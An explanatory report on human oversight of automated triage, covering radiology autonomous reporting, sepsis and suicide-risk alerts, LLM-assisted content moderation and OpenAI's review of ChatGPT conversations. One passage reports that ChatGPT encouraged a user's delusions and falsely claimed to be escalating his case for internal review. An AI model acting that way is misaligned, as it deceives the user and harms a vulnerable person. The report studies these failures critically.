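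Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see mostly abnormal X-rays may become less sure of what normal looks like, and that trainees may never learn it properly. They suggest leaving some normal X-rays in the worklist. Reading them would take up some of the time saved, but could also serve as the random check.

### What approvals and laws allow

A company needs a CE mark to sell a medical device in the European Union. ChestLink's mark is for class IIb, the second-highest of four risk classes. Blake (2026) reports in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that Vara's certificate of September 2026 covers 32 European countries. A CE mark neither obliges nor entitles a screening programme to use the product in this way. The German programme, for instance, requires two independent radiologists to interpret each exam, so it would have to change its rules first.

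Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the setting.

Article 14 does not require a person to check every medical result. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, it generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The absence of such a rule for medical devices supports Vara's view that monitoring a whole site can count as human oversight. But the article also says that the overseer must be able to disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation". A radiologist can hardly do that for an exam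 that nobody has opened, unless something else draws attention to it.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties from 2 August 2027 to AI in medical devices that need outside certification. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, Vara obtained its certificate before Article 14 applied to it.

British law is stricter. The UK's rules on medical radiation require a human operator to be the final signatory on a report, so autonomous reporting is currently illegal there, according to Nash and colleagues. The rules also define a report as a clinical evaluation, which may need more than the image. For example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. If the law changed, hospitals would probably have to let patients opt out of autonomous reporting, because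 British data protection law gives people rights against significant decisions made by software alone.

American regulators have so far moved more towards AI that drafts reports than AI that defers decisions to people. In June 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its "breakthrough" designation to Aidoc's First Read, an AI that drafts preliminary reports on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit Aidoc to sell the product.

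Liability is unsettled too. The instructions for most radiology AI make the health professional who uses it responsible for every decision. Nash and colleagues point out that this makes little sense when no professional took part in the decision. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible, and others the hospital that chose the system. Nash and colleagues expect that the courts will have to help decide.

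## Hospital studies of clinical risk scores

A clinical risk score estimates how likely a patient is to get worse, for example to develop sepsis, need intensive care or attempt suicide. Hospitals use these scores for triage, and most of the evidence concerns sepsis.

### From the patient's record to an alert

At the two emergency departments that use COMPOSER, software collects each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and other details from the electronic record every hour and recalculates the risk of sepsis. If the score is above a threshold, an alert listing the main reasons for the score appears when a nurse next opens the patient's chart. The nurse can answer that they suspect no infection, that treatment is already under way, or that they will tell a doctor immediately. The first answer silences the alert for 8 hours and the other two for 12. The nurse can also close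 the chart without answering.

Other systems follow the same steps but differ in timing and recipients. The Epic Sepsis Model, from a large American maker of electronic records, recalculates its score every 15 minutes. TREWS, developed at Johns Hopkins University, prompts a clinician to confirm or dismiss suspected sepsis.

The accuracy of a clinical risk score is difficult to measure because people who see the score try to prevent the event it predicts. This problem does not arise with mammograms, since the AI's score cannot change whether the image shows a cancer.

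Suppose a score flags 500 patients, of whom 100 would develop sepsis without early treatment. If the alerts lead to treatment that prevents sepsis in 30 of those 100, the 30 count as false alarms, and the measured precision falls from 20% to 14% even though the score flagged them correctly.

Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Researchers usually identify septic patients from their records using the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of organ trouble and a suspected infection. A doctor's orders for antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for bacteria) count as suspicion. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for someone whose organ trouble has another cause, that patient may count as septic and the alert as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that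 this may have inflated the accuracy they measured for Epic's current model.

A risk score can also depend on treatment decisions. Epic's first model, released in 2018, used antibiotic orders as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time. This figure fell to 63% with only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before they ordered a blood culture. These are probably AUROC values, in which case 53% is barely better than chance.

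A hospital can avoid some of these problems by first testing a score in a silent trial. The COMPOSER team ran one while doctors reviewed the score's output. Such a trial can show how accurate a score is, but not whether its alerts help anyone.

### How COMPOSER recognises unfamiliar patients

Hospitals differ in how often they measure things, and they usually measure sicker patients more often. A model that relied on the frequency of measurements might therefore fail at another hospital. To prevent this, Shashikumar and colleagues made COMPOSER shrink each measurement towards the average as it ages, using the formula

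weight = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−α² × hours / 24)))

A fresh measurement has a weight of 1. The model learns a separate α for each type of measurement, so the weight can fall faster for some types than for others. With α = 1, a measurement has a weight of 0.54 after one day and 0.24 after two.

A small neural network then condenses the record into a shorter list of numbers, which COMPOSER compares with its stored sets of septic and non-septic examples. For each set, it adds up the new record's similarity to all the stored examples, and a low total means the record is unusual. COMPOSER then calculates the share of stored examples that are at least as unusual as the new record.

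If a set has 1,000 examples and 80 are at least as unusual as the new record, the share is 8%, which is above the 5% minimum, so the record passes. If only 30 are, the share is 3% and the record fails for that set. COMPOSER gives a risk score if the record passes for at least one set, and returns "indeterminate" if it fails for both. Passing for the septic set does not mean the patient has sepsis, because a separate network calculates the risk afterwards.

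Shashikumar and colleagues chose the stored examples by trying different limits on missing data and prediction error and keeping the examples that gave the best results, counting a missed case of sepsis as worse than a false alarm. In intensive care, COMPOSER rejected 25% to 28% of hourly records from non-septic patients and 12% to 14% from septic patients. Both rates were lower in emergency departments. Patients get a new assessment every hour, so a single rejection rarely matters. Across the six patient groups, a median of 1.1% of septic patients had every record from their septic period rejected.

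The researchers compared COMPOSER with a simpler neural network at a hospital system that had supplied no training data. In intensive care, COMPOSER reduced false alarms from 0.296 to 0.043 per patient per hour, or from about six an hour to fewer than one in a 20-bed unit. In the emergency departments, it reduced them by 78%.

Shashikumar and colleagues credit the "indeterminate" label for this reduction. However, the simpler network also lacked COMPOSER's way of handling old measurements, so the comparison does not show the effect of abstention alone. Precision in intensive care also rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%. It should have risen sharply if COMPOSER raised nearly as many true alarms and only a seventh as many false ones, so the two measures probably count alarms differently.

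Some of the remaining false alarms may still be useful. About half were for patients who had another serious problem or risk within 72 hours, such as needing mechanical ventilation, or who developed sepsis after the 48 hours that COMPOSER covers.

Sensitivity varied across hospitals even with the conformal test. The researchers chose a threshold for 80% sensitivity on the training data, but that threshold caught only 70.5% of the septic hours in the other system's emergency departments. A hospital would still need to check the threshold on its own patients.

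### Deaths before and after COMPOSER

COMPOSER went live in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared the 1,152 septic patients from the next five months with 5,065 from the previous 23 months.

| | Before | Expected without COMPOSER | With COMPOSER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
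| Received the full set of recommended early treatment | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Moved to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

The middle column shows a statistical model's prediction, based on the earlier months, of what would have happened without the alerts. The model accounted for the season, the number of patients, their other illnesses and COVID-19 infections, among other factors. The study's main result is the difference between 11.4% and 9.5%, which is 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 fewer deaths. The change in transfers to intensive care could be due to chance.

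More than half of that reduction depends on the prediction that deaths would have risen. Compared with the actual rate before COMPOSER, there were only about nine fewer deaths. Some rise was plausible, because the alerts ran mainly in winter, when septic patients tend to do worse. But the earlier data included only two winter periods, both during the pandemic, so the model was based on little data about ordinary winters.

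The number of alerts also makes a reduction of 22 deaths hard to attribute to the alerts alone. COMPOSER produced about 235 alerts a month, or 1,120 in total. If one in five was correct, as in earlier tests, they flagged about 225 septic patients. At a death rate of 11.4%, about 26 of these patients would have died without COMPOSER, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of these deaths. A larger share of the alerts may have been correct in use, or they may have flagged patients at higher risk of death. Boussina and colleagues suggest that introducing the system made staff more aware of sepsis in general, which could have helped patients who never triggered an alert.

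The definition of sepsis is another possible explanation. To count as septic, a patient needed a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. If the alerts led doctors to treat some milder cases this way, the death rate among "septic" patients would fall even if the alerts saved no lives. The number of septic patients rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day. On the extreme assumption that all the additional patients were mild cases who survived, the death rate among the others was about 10.5%, slightly higher than before COMPOSER. But winter may account for the increase in septic patients, and patients were about equally ill at the onset of sepsis in both periods.

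Nurses responded to about 55% of alerts by saying they would tell a doctor, and Boussina and colleagues found that these patients received antibiotics sooner. In their example of an 80-year-old man, the expected time from arrival to antibiotics was 7.7 hours if the nurse gave this answer and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. The researchers present this as a plausible way the alerts saved lives. But their figures imply about 8.6 hours for the same man if the nurse answered that treatment was already under way. The alert can't have helped such patients much, so much of the difference probably reflects which patients staff already recognised as ill.

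Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, the one that mainly serves poorer patients. The study had no comparison hospital, and it did not measure harms such as unnecessary antibiotics in people without sepsis. The study provides encouraging evidence that COMPOSER improved treatment, but much weaker evidence that it prevented 22 deaths.

### What quick confirmation of a TREWS alert shows

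The main TREWS study, by Adams and colleagues in 2022, covered 590,736 patients at five hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the analysis focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one did (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). Early confirmation was also associated with less organ failure and shorter hospital stays.

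Clinicians decided which alerts to confirm quickly, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Suppose 1,000 septic patients have typical symptoms and a 10% risk of death, while another 1,000 have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. If clinicians quickly confirm alerts for 80% of the typical cases and 40% of the confusing ones, the death rate is 13.3% among patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly and 17.5% among the rest, even if speed makes no difference.

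Adjustment can remove this bias only if the records include what made a case confusing. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, since clinicians may respond fastest to the sickest patients. Taj and colleagues rate the study's risk of bias as serious, partly because quick confirmation may also depend on staffing.

Even without bias, the comparison would measure only the benefit of responding quickly to an alert. Every patient in it had triggered an alert, so it cannot show how they would have done in a hospital without TREWS. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* says a "trial" showed lower sepsis mortality with TREWS, but nobody had assigned patients or hospitals to use TREWS or go without it.

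### The Epic Sepsis Model before and after its revision

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model before outsiders had tested it thoroughly. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The model had an AUROC of 0.63. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. About one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

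How often the model could have given doctors new information matters more. It flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

Epic had reported better results. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis using billing codes. Later tests by other hospitals produced AUROC values from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the first version in two county emergency departments. Wong and colleagues count this study among the tests in which the model performed poorly.

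Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can adjust it with their own past data. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, right after each began using it. They set the threshold at each site so the model would catch 60% of septic patients.

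| Health system | AUROC per visit | Threshold (0–100) | Alerted patients who developed sepsis | Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | Median warning before clinicians suspected sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 | 3.2 hours |

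The new version did better than the old one at every site and every threshold. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. But one hospital cannot simply copy another's threshold from the table, because at Michigan a threshold of 37 would have missed many of the patients that a threshold of 14 caught.

The model was most accurate at the sites where it generally gave less warning time. Wong and colleagues think it is better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital than sepsis that develops during a stay. At Emory, where the median warning time was shortest, 71.5% of cases began in the emergency department. Sepsis that develops on a ward is harder to predict, and an early warning there may help more.

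The 60% sensitivity also leaves out patients who met the definition of sepsis in the first hour. Wong and colleagues excluded them because Epic advises against using scores from that hour if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of those with sepsis, and including them lowers the sensitivity to about 42%. Many of them probably arrived visibly ill, however, so staff might not have learned much from an alert.

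The number of alerts per true case depends heavily on how researchers count. Per visit, the new model flagged four to eight patients for each one who developed sepsis. The table's higher figures, from 21 to 35, come from counting every 15-minute score above the threshold as an alert, and counting that alert as correct only if sepsis follows within 12 hours. With a four-hour window, the range is 24 to 69. The AUROC also depends on the method. At Michigan, it was 0.82 per visit but 0.75 when the researchers compared each score with what happened in the next 12 hours.

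A hospital would not show staff all of these alerts. Silencing repeats for eight hours greatly reduces the number, but it does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. Counts per visit are more relevant if an alert puts a patient on a watchlist, while counts per prediction are more relevant if someone has to go to the bedside for every alert.

Wong and colleagues did not study whether the new version saves lives. Staff saw its alerts during the test, so the alerts may have influenced which patients received antibiotics and were counted as septic. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four sites, which suggests that any such effect was small.

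### When staff stop responding

Alert fatigue sets in when people see so many alerts, most of them false, that they begin to ignore them. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, the University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that COVID-19 may have made the model less accurate, and that even correct alerts can disrupt care when staff are overstretched. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at another health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

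Staff responded much more often to the other two systems. Nurses answered about 94% of COMPOSER's alerts, and the average nurse saw fewer than two a month. For TREWS, *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of 31,591 alerts, most of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. That is high precision for a sepsis alert, although the clinicians had seen the alert before they judged the patient. TREWS also raised an alert only after a sign of organ trouble, a change that clinicians had asked for. This probably prevented some false alarms but may have delayed the warnings.

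These differences do not prove that fewer or better alerts cause higher response rates, because the hospitals that used COMPOSER and TREWS also put more work into introducing them. At UC San Diego, preparation took about six months and included surveys of nurses, training, and changes to the alert based on the nurses' comments. A hospital that switches on a supplier's model without such preparation may get a different response.

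### Trials and studies with comparison groups

Randomised trials of sepsis alerts have been small. Taj and colleagues searched for AI tools that clinicians used in general adult medicine up to May 2026, and found two:

- Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) studied 598 septic patients at one American emergency department. For half of them, roughly, Epic's first model showed the doctor a flag and sent a message to a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without. Patients in the alert group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1 days against 22.5).
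- Kijpaisalratana and colleagues (2024) compared an AI alert with an ordinary rule-based one for 574 septic patients in Thailand. With the AI, 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1%. The median wait fell only from 50 to 46 minutes.

The American result is surprising because the first Epic model did badly in outside tests. The message to the pharmacist may explain it, since a pharmacist can prepare antibiotics quickly even if the doctor has overlooked the flag. The trial did not test the flag and the message separately.

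Other trials have had mixed results. An earlier trial with 142 patients found fewer deaths with AI sepsis monitoring, while a trial by Scott and colleagues found no material effect on sepsis outcomes, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*.

The strongest evidence on general deterioration comes from a larger but non-randomised study. Escobar and colleagues (2020) followed the staged introduction of Advance Alert Monitor at 19 American hospitals. Trained nurses in a remote centre reviewed high scores and contacted the hospital's rapid response team when needed. Taj and colleagues report that 15,487 hospital stays reached the alert threshold where the system was running, and 28,462 where it had not yet started. After adjustment, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the system (95% confidence interval 10% to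 22%).

This comparison is better than the one for TREWS because the hospital's start date, rather than a clinician's judgment of the patient, determined who got the benefit of an alert. It also has the contemporary comparison group that the COMPOSER study lacked. But hospitals that started early may have had better computer systems or rapid response teams. A deterioration study by Verma and colleagues shows why a comparison group matters. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that deaths fell after the hospital introduced its tool, but once the researchers allowed for changes in the comparison group, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

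One large randomised trial, by Lin and colleagues (2024) in Taiwan, did find fewer deaths. It tested an AI that uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of death. Among 15,965 patients, 3.6% died within 90 days when doctors received the AI's report and warnings, compared with 4.3% when they did not. The benefit was mainly among patients the AI rated as high-risk, which is where it should appear, because the warnings were about those patients. Taj and colleagues nevertheless treat this as a limitation.

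*Nurses as guardians of time* describes CONCERN, a deterioration score that looks for patterns in nurses' notes and measurements that suggest the nurses are worried about a patient. CONCERN uses this signal deliberately, whereas the first Epic model picked it up by accident. A score like this may add little to what the nurse already suspects, but it can bring that suspicion to a doctor's attention.

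There is much less evidence on LLMs. In the only LLM trial that Taj and colleagues found, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4, and their scores hardly differed (76% against 74%). The trial tested advice from a model that is now old, and it involved no real patients. The team behind COMPOSER has also combined its score with an LLM and tried the combined system in live use. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes how the LLM assesses only patients whose scores fall in an uncertain range, so doubtful cases go to a second AI before any alert reaches a person. The LLM considers 19 possible diagnoses, including severe sepsis and conditions that resemble it, such as a heart attack or a blood clot in the lung.

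### Interrupting doctors about suicide risk

Alerts that interrupt people cause more fatigue than passive ones, but passive ones are easy to miss. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a randomised trial at neurology clinics of Vanderbilt University Medical Center. These clinics treat some patients with a raised risk of suicide, such as those with Huntington disease, but do not routinely ask every patient about suicide.

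When a patient checked in, a model used diagnoses, medicines, past visits and personal details to estimate the probability of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the system showed one of two alerts at random, either a window that opened on the clinician's screen or just the words "elevated suicide risk score" in the patient's summary panel. The model flagged 596 of 7,732 visits, or 8%.

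| | Interrupting alert | Passive alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The rate of screening decisions was about 11 times as high with the interrupting alert. Walsh and colleagues describe this as "18-fold higher rates", but 18 is the odds ratio. Clinicians still passed over more than half of the interrupting alerts, and in nearly half of the visits where they chose to assess the patient, they recorded no assessment.

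In the same months of the previous year, without any alert, clinicians documented an assessment in 8% of visits by similar patients. The rate with the passive alert was about half that, but the alert is unlikely to have caused the drop. The two figures may not be comparable, because the trial's figures seem to cover only visits in which the clinician responded to the alert, while the earlier figure came from a search of all notes.

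The trial was too small to show whether either alert prevents suicide attempts, and the researchers recorded none within 30 days in either group. That raises doubts about the model's calibration, because its average predicted risk of about 3.3% implies about 20 attempts after the 596 visits. Prevention cannot explain their absence, because clinicians assessed almost nobody in the passive group. The medical centre's records may have missed attempts that other hospitals treated, but probably not 20. The model may still rank patients usefully, but it apparently overestimated their risk in these clinics.

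*Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial*, published in 2025, describes a larger, planned trial of a suicide risk model among mental health patients in three health systems. In a stepped-wedge trial, groups of clinics start using the tool at different, randomly chosen times, so those still waiting serve as the comparison. At present, the assessment may end if a patient misses the screening questionnaire or denies having suicidal thoughts. A risk model could prompt a clinician to ask further questions.

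*Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts*, from 2020, found that the extra work would depend on the model's accuracy, the threshold, how clinics handle repeated alerts for the same patient, and how many of the flagged patients their clinicians already know to be at risk.

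## Human review in live moderation queues and chatbot services

Online platforms and chatbot companies have people review flagged content, but they publish little about how well this works. One of the few detailed studies comes from Google.

### Five ways to combine an LLM with human raters

Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, tested whether an LLM could take over or improve part of the work of Google's raters, who decide whether content breaks the company's policies. They used 50,000 English comments that raters had already judged. These included 10,000 violations for each of four policies (hate speech, violent extremism, harassment and election misinformation) and 10,000 comments that broke none. The LLM was PaLM 2, from 2023, so current models would probably do better.

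The researchers gave the LLM a policy as a numbered list, followed by a comment, and asked whether the comment broke the policy. For most policies, the LLM was most accurate when the prompt also contained five similar comments with the raters' verdicts, three of them violations and two harmless. With these examples, its answers matched the raters' verdicts on 91.1% of comments for both hate speech and violent extremism, 90.1% for harassment and 98.2% for election misinformation. Accuracy fell by two to five percentage points when the researchers reversed one of the five verdicts in the prompt.

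The researchers used the probability that the LLM gave to "yes" as a confidence score. By moving the cut-off, they simulated several arrangements on the same comments with a single prompt.

| Arrangement | What the LLM does | Result on past comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-filtering | Clears the harmless-looking comments, and people judge the rest | Clears 85% to 99% of harmless comments at a sensitivity of 95% |
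| Rapid escalation | Acts alone on clear violations, and people judge the rest | Catches 49% to 99.7% of violations at a precision of 95% |
| Autonomous rating | Decides every case | Agrees with raters on 90% to 98% of comments |
| Validation | Checks raters' verdicts, and more people judge the disagreements | Disagrees with raters on 7.4% of 80,000 decisions |
| Assistance | Points out relevant passages to the rater | Tested only in a live queue |

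Pre-filtering and rapid escalation are forms of deferral, validation resembles the double reading of mammograms, and assistance is advice.

Half of the comments in each simulated queue were violations, so rapid escalation would be less precise in a queue where violations were rarer. For hate speech, the LLM could catch 60.6% of violations at a precision of 95.2%, but precision at the same setting would be only about 69% if 10% of the comments were hate speech. The pre-filtering results depend less on the share of violations, because sensitivity and specificity do not change with it.

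The raters were sometimes wrong too. The researchers reviewed 400 comments on which the LLM and the raters disagreed. Depending on the policy, they sided with the LLM on 34% to 49% and with the rater on 43% to 52%, and they could not settle the rest without more context. The LLM's true accuracy may therefore be somewhat higher than the figures above. But the researchers were not trained raters, and they lacked the surrounding conversation that the raters had seen.

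### What the LLM would have missed in a live queue

Thomas and colleagues also tried pre-filtering on a live queue of content that users had reported under more than 20 policies. About 90% of such reports are mistaken. They estimated that the LLM could remove 41.5% of the queue while keeping 95.1% of the harmful items.

The LLM ran in shadow mode, like the silent trials in hospitals, so it closed no cases, and people rated all 2,700 sampled items as usual over 30 days. The LLM would have cleared 4.9% of the harmful items. If it had been making the decisions, nobody would have reviewed them.

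| | LLM closes the report | A person decides | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful items | 13 | 257 | 270 |
| Harmless items | 1,107 | 1,323 | 2,430 |
| Total | 1,120 | 1,580 | 2,700 |

About one in 86 closed reports would concern a harmful item. At the same rates, a queue of a million reports would contain about 4,900 such misses. These items would stay online unless another user reported them or another detector caught them. Thomas and colleagues do not state which policies the missed items broke, so the 13 could all be borderline insults or include a serious threat. They also do not report how many violations raters miss on their own, so it is hard to judge whether 4.9% is a large loss. With about 270 harmful items in the sample, the true sensitivity could plausibly be between 92% and 97%.

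A platform could choose a more cautious cut-off for the most serious harms. In the simulations, when sensitivity rose from 95% to 99%, the share of harmless comments that the LLM could clear fell from 86% to 55% for violent extremism, but only from 99% to 98% for election misinformation. A platform could also have people check a random sample of closed reports. At a rate of one miss in 86, they would find about 12 misses in 1,000 reports, so this check would detect a problem much faster than it would for normal chest X-rays.

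The LLM cleared only about 46% of the harmless reports in the live queue, compared with at least 85% of the harmless comments in the simulations. One likely reason is that the researchers put all the policies into a single prompt to limit cost and complexity. In an earlier test, combining just four policies had lowered accuracy by 2 to 14 points, with the largest loss for the policy at the end of the prompt. So for the live queue, they shortened the policies and made them broader. A rule against racial stereotypes, for instance, might become a rule against any mention of a person's race. Broader policies produce more false alarms, but people would review those.

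Long prompts also reduce the savings. Thomas and colleagues suggest that an LLM costs about a hundredth as much as a human rater, which they assume costs 8 cents per item. But they estimate that checking 50,000 comments against four policies combined in one prompt would cost $762, or about 1.5 cents per comment, which is closer to a fifth of the human price. Most of that pays for processing the policy text again with every comment. These prices are old, but longer rules will still raise the cost.

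### Highlighting passages for raters

In a separate pilot, raters who had volunteered judged more than 500 items over two weeks with the words that the LLM identified as relevant highlighted. Their sensitivity was 9 percentage points higher and their precision 11 points higher than in the previous two weeks, when they had worked without highlighting. Their time per item did not change significantly.

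These gains are larger than those in most experiments on AI advice, but the pilot's design was weaker. The raters judged different items in the two periods, and there was no comparison group, so easier items could explain part of the improvement. Volunteers may also have been more willing than other raters to use the highlights well. Thomas and colleagues do not report the raters' initial sensitivity or precision, so it is unclear how much room they had to improve.

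Highlighting could suit deferred cases because it can give the rater some of the LLM's information without its verdict. But Thomas and colleagues warn that this kind of assistance could bias raters towards agreeing with the LLM. A rater might also skim the unmarked parts of a long text and miss a threat there.

### How OpenAI reviews ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's review of ChatGPT conversations, described earlier, is the best-documented example among chatbot companies. It involves three decisions, and software makes only one of them.

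| Step | Who decides | Question | Possible results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Software | Does this account or conversation need review? | A flag or no action |
| Review | Trained staff | Did the user break the rules, or might they commit violence? | Dismissal, a ban or escalation |
| Investigation | Staff, with expert help on difficult cases | Is there an imminent and credible risk to others? | A report to the police or no report |

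The detection software includes classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which recognises copies of known files. Reviewers consider flagged messages together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because software may detect worrying signs without capturing the user's intent. Investigators use structured criteria to assess risk, with advice from mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. Users can appeal against a ban.

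Half of the comments in Google's study had 11 words or fewer, and the LLM was less accurate on longer ones, possibly because it missed short harmful passages in otherwise harmless text. ChatGPT conversations can be thousands of times longer than these comments.

Some cases go to parents instead of the police. If parents have linked their account to their teenager's, OpenAI may notify them when both the software and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The notice contains only what parents need to keep the teenager safe, and they cannot read the conversation. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that this safeguard did not work as promised.

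Users may also believe that a person has taken over their case when nobody has. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged for nearly a month. When Brooks wanted to report this to OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely said it was escalating the conversation for internal review. Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT sent to Brooks. Such flags help little unless they stop the conversation or reach a reviewer in time.

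### More than 200 referrals, with little to compare them to

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, or slightly more than two a day. Since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, that is at most about one referral per million users.

Rijo points out that OpenAI also does not state which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats against specific people, or whether the total rose from earlier quarters. An increase could mean that more users were planning violence, that the software had become more sensitive, or that staff had lowered their threshold for calling the police.

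Even complete figures on referrals and arrests could not show how many threats the system misses. To estimate this, OpenAI would need to have people read a random sample of unflagged conversations, or check whether users who later committed violence had discussed it with ChatGPT. Reading the sample would invade the privacy of many innocent users and would probably find very few threats.

OpenAI has promised to publish a safety report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but the company has not committed to any particular metrics. It also plans to let ChatGPT end a chat when a user keeps fixating on hurting someone. OpenAI has not promised to publish how often this happens, which would be useful to know because the software makes the decision without a human reviewer.

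### Flag, ban and no referral before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, the person later suspected of the Tumbler Ridge shooting described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's software detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police.

About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some considered them warning signs, according to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Management decided not to contact the police, and OpenAI banned the account. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which its rules then required for a referral.

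The shooting happened about eight months later, in February 2026. Canadian police alleged that the 18-year-old suspect killed eight people and injured about 25, Bloomberg reported. After the suspect's name became public, OpenAI discovered the suspect's second ChatGPT account and shared it with the police. The company's existing system for detecting banned users who return had failed to identify the suspect.

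The software therefore worked on the first account but not the second. A more sensitive detector would not have changed the decision in June 2025, because people had already read the messages. It might have led them to the second account, but O'Leary does not describe what the user wrote there, so it is unclear whether there was anything to detect.

The killings alone do not prove that the decision not to call the police was wrong. The employees could not know what would happen, and they presumably see many violent conversations that lead to nothing. Judging their threshold fairly would require knowing how many other users had written similar things and what those users went on to do. The police might not have found grounds to act, and their involvement might not have prevented an attack eight months later. But concern about the messages is not purely hindsight, since some employees raised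 it at the time.

OpenAI has since changed its criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before staff can treat the risk as imminent. O'Leary writes that, under the new rules, the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. The letter dates the work on these criteria to "several months ago", which suggests that it began before the shooting. O'Leary does not mention whether OpenAI rechecked the accounts it had already banned. Doing so would be an obvious precaution, although it would add to the reviewers' workload.

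OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police. For its software, it promised better detection of banned users who return and regular checks of the detection thresholds.

### Missed threats and wrongful reports

Critics of systems like OpenAI's fear two opposite errors: the company may keep a real threat to itself, or it may report someone who would never have hurt anyone. A version of the general cost rule shows how the two are related. Let p be the probability that a user will carry out an attack and q the chance that a referral would prevent it. If M is the harm done by an attack and W the harm done by a wrongful report, a referral is worthwhile when

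p × q × M > (1 − p) × W

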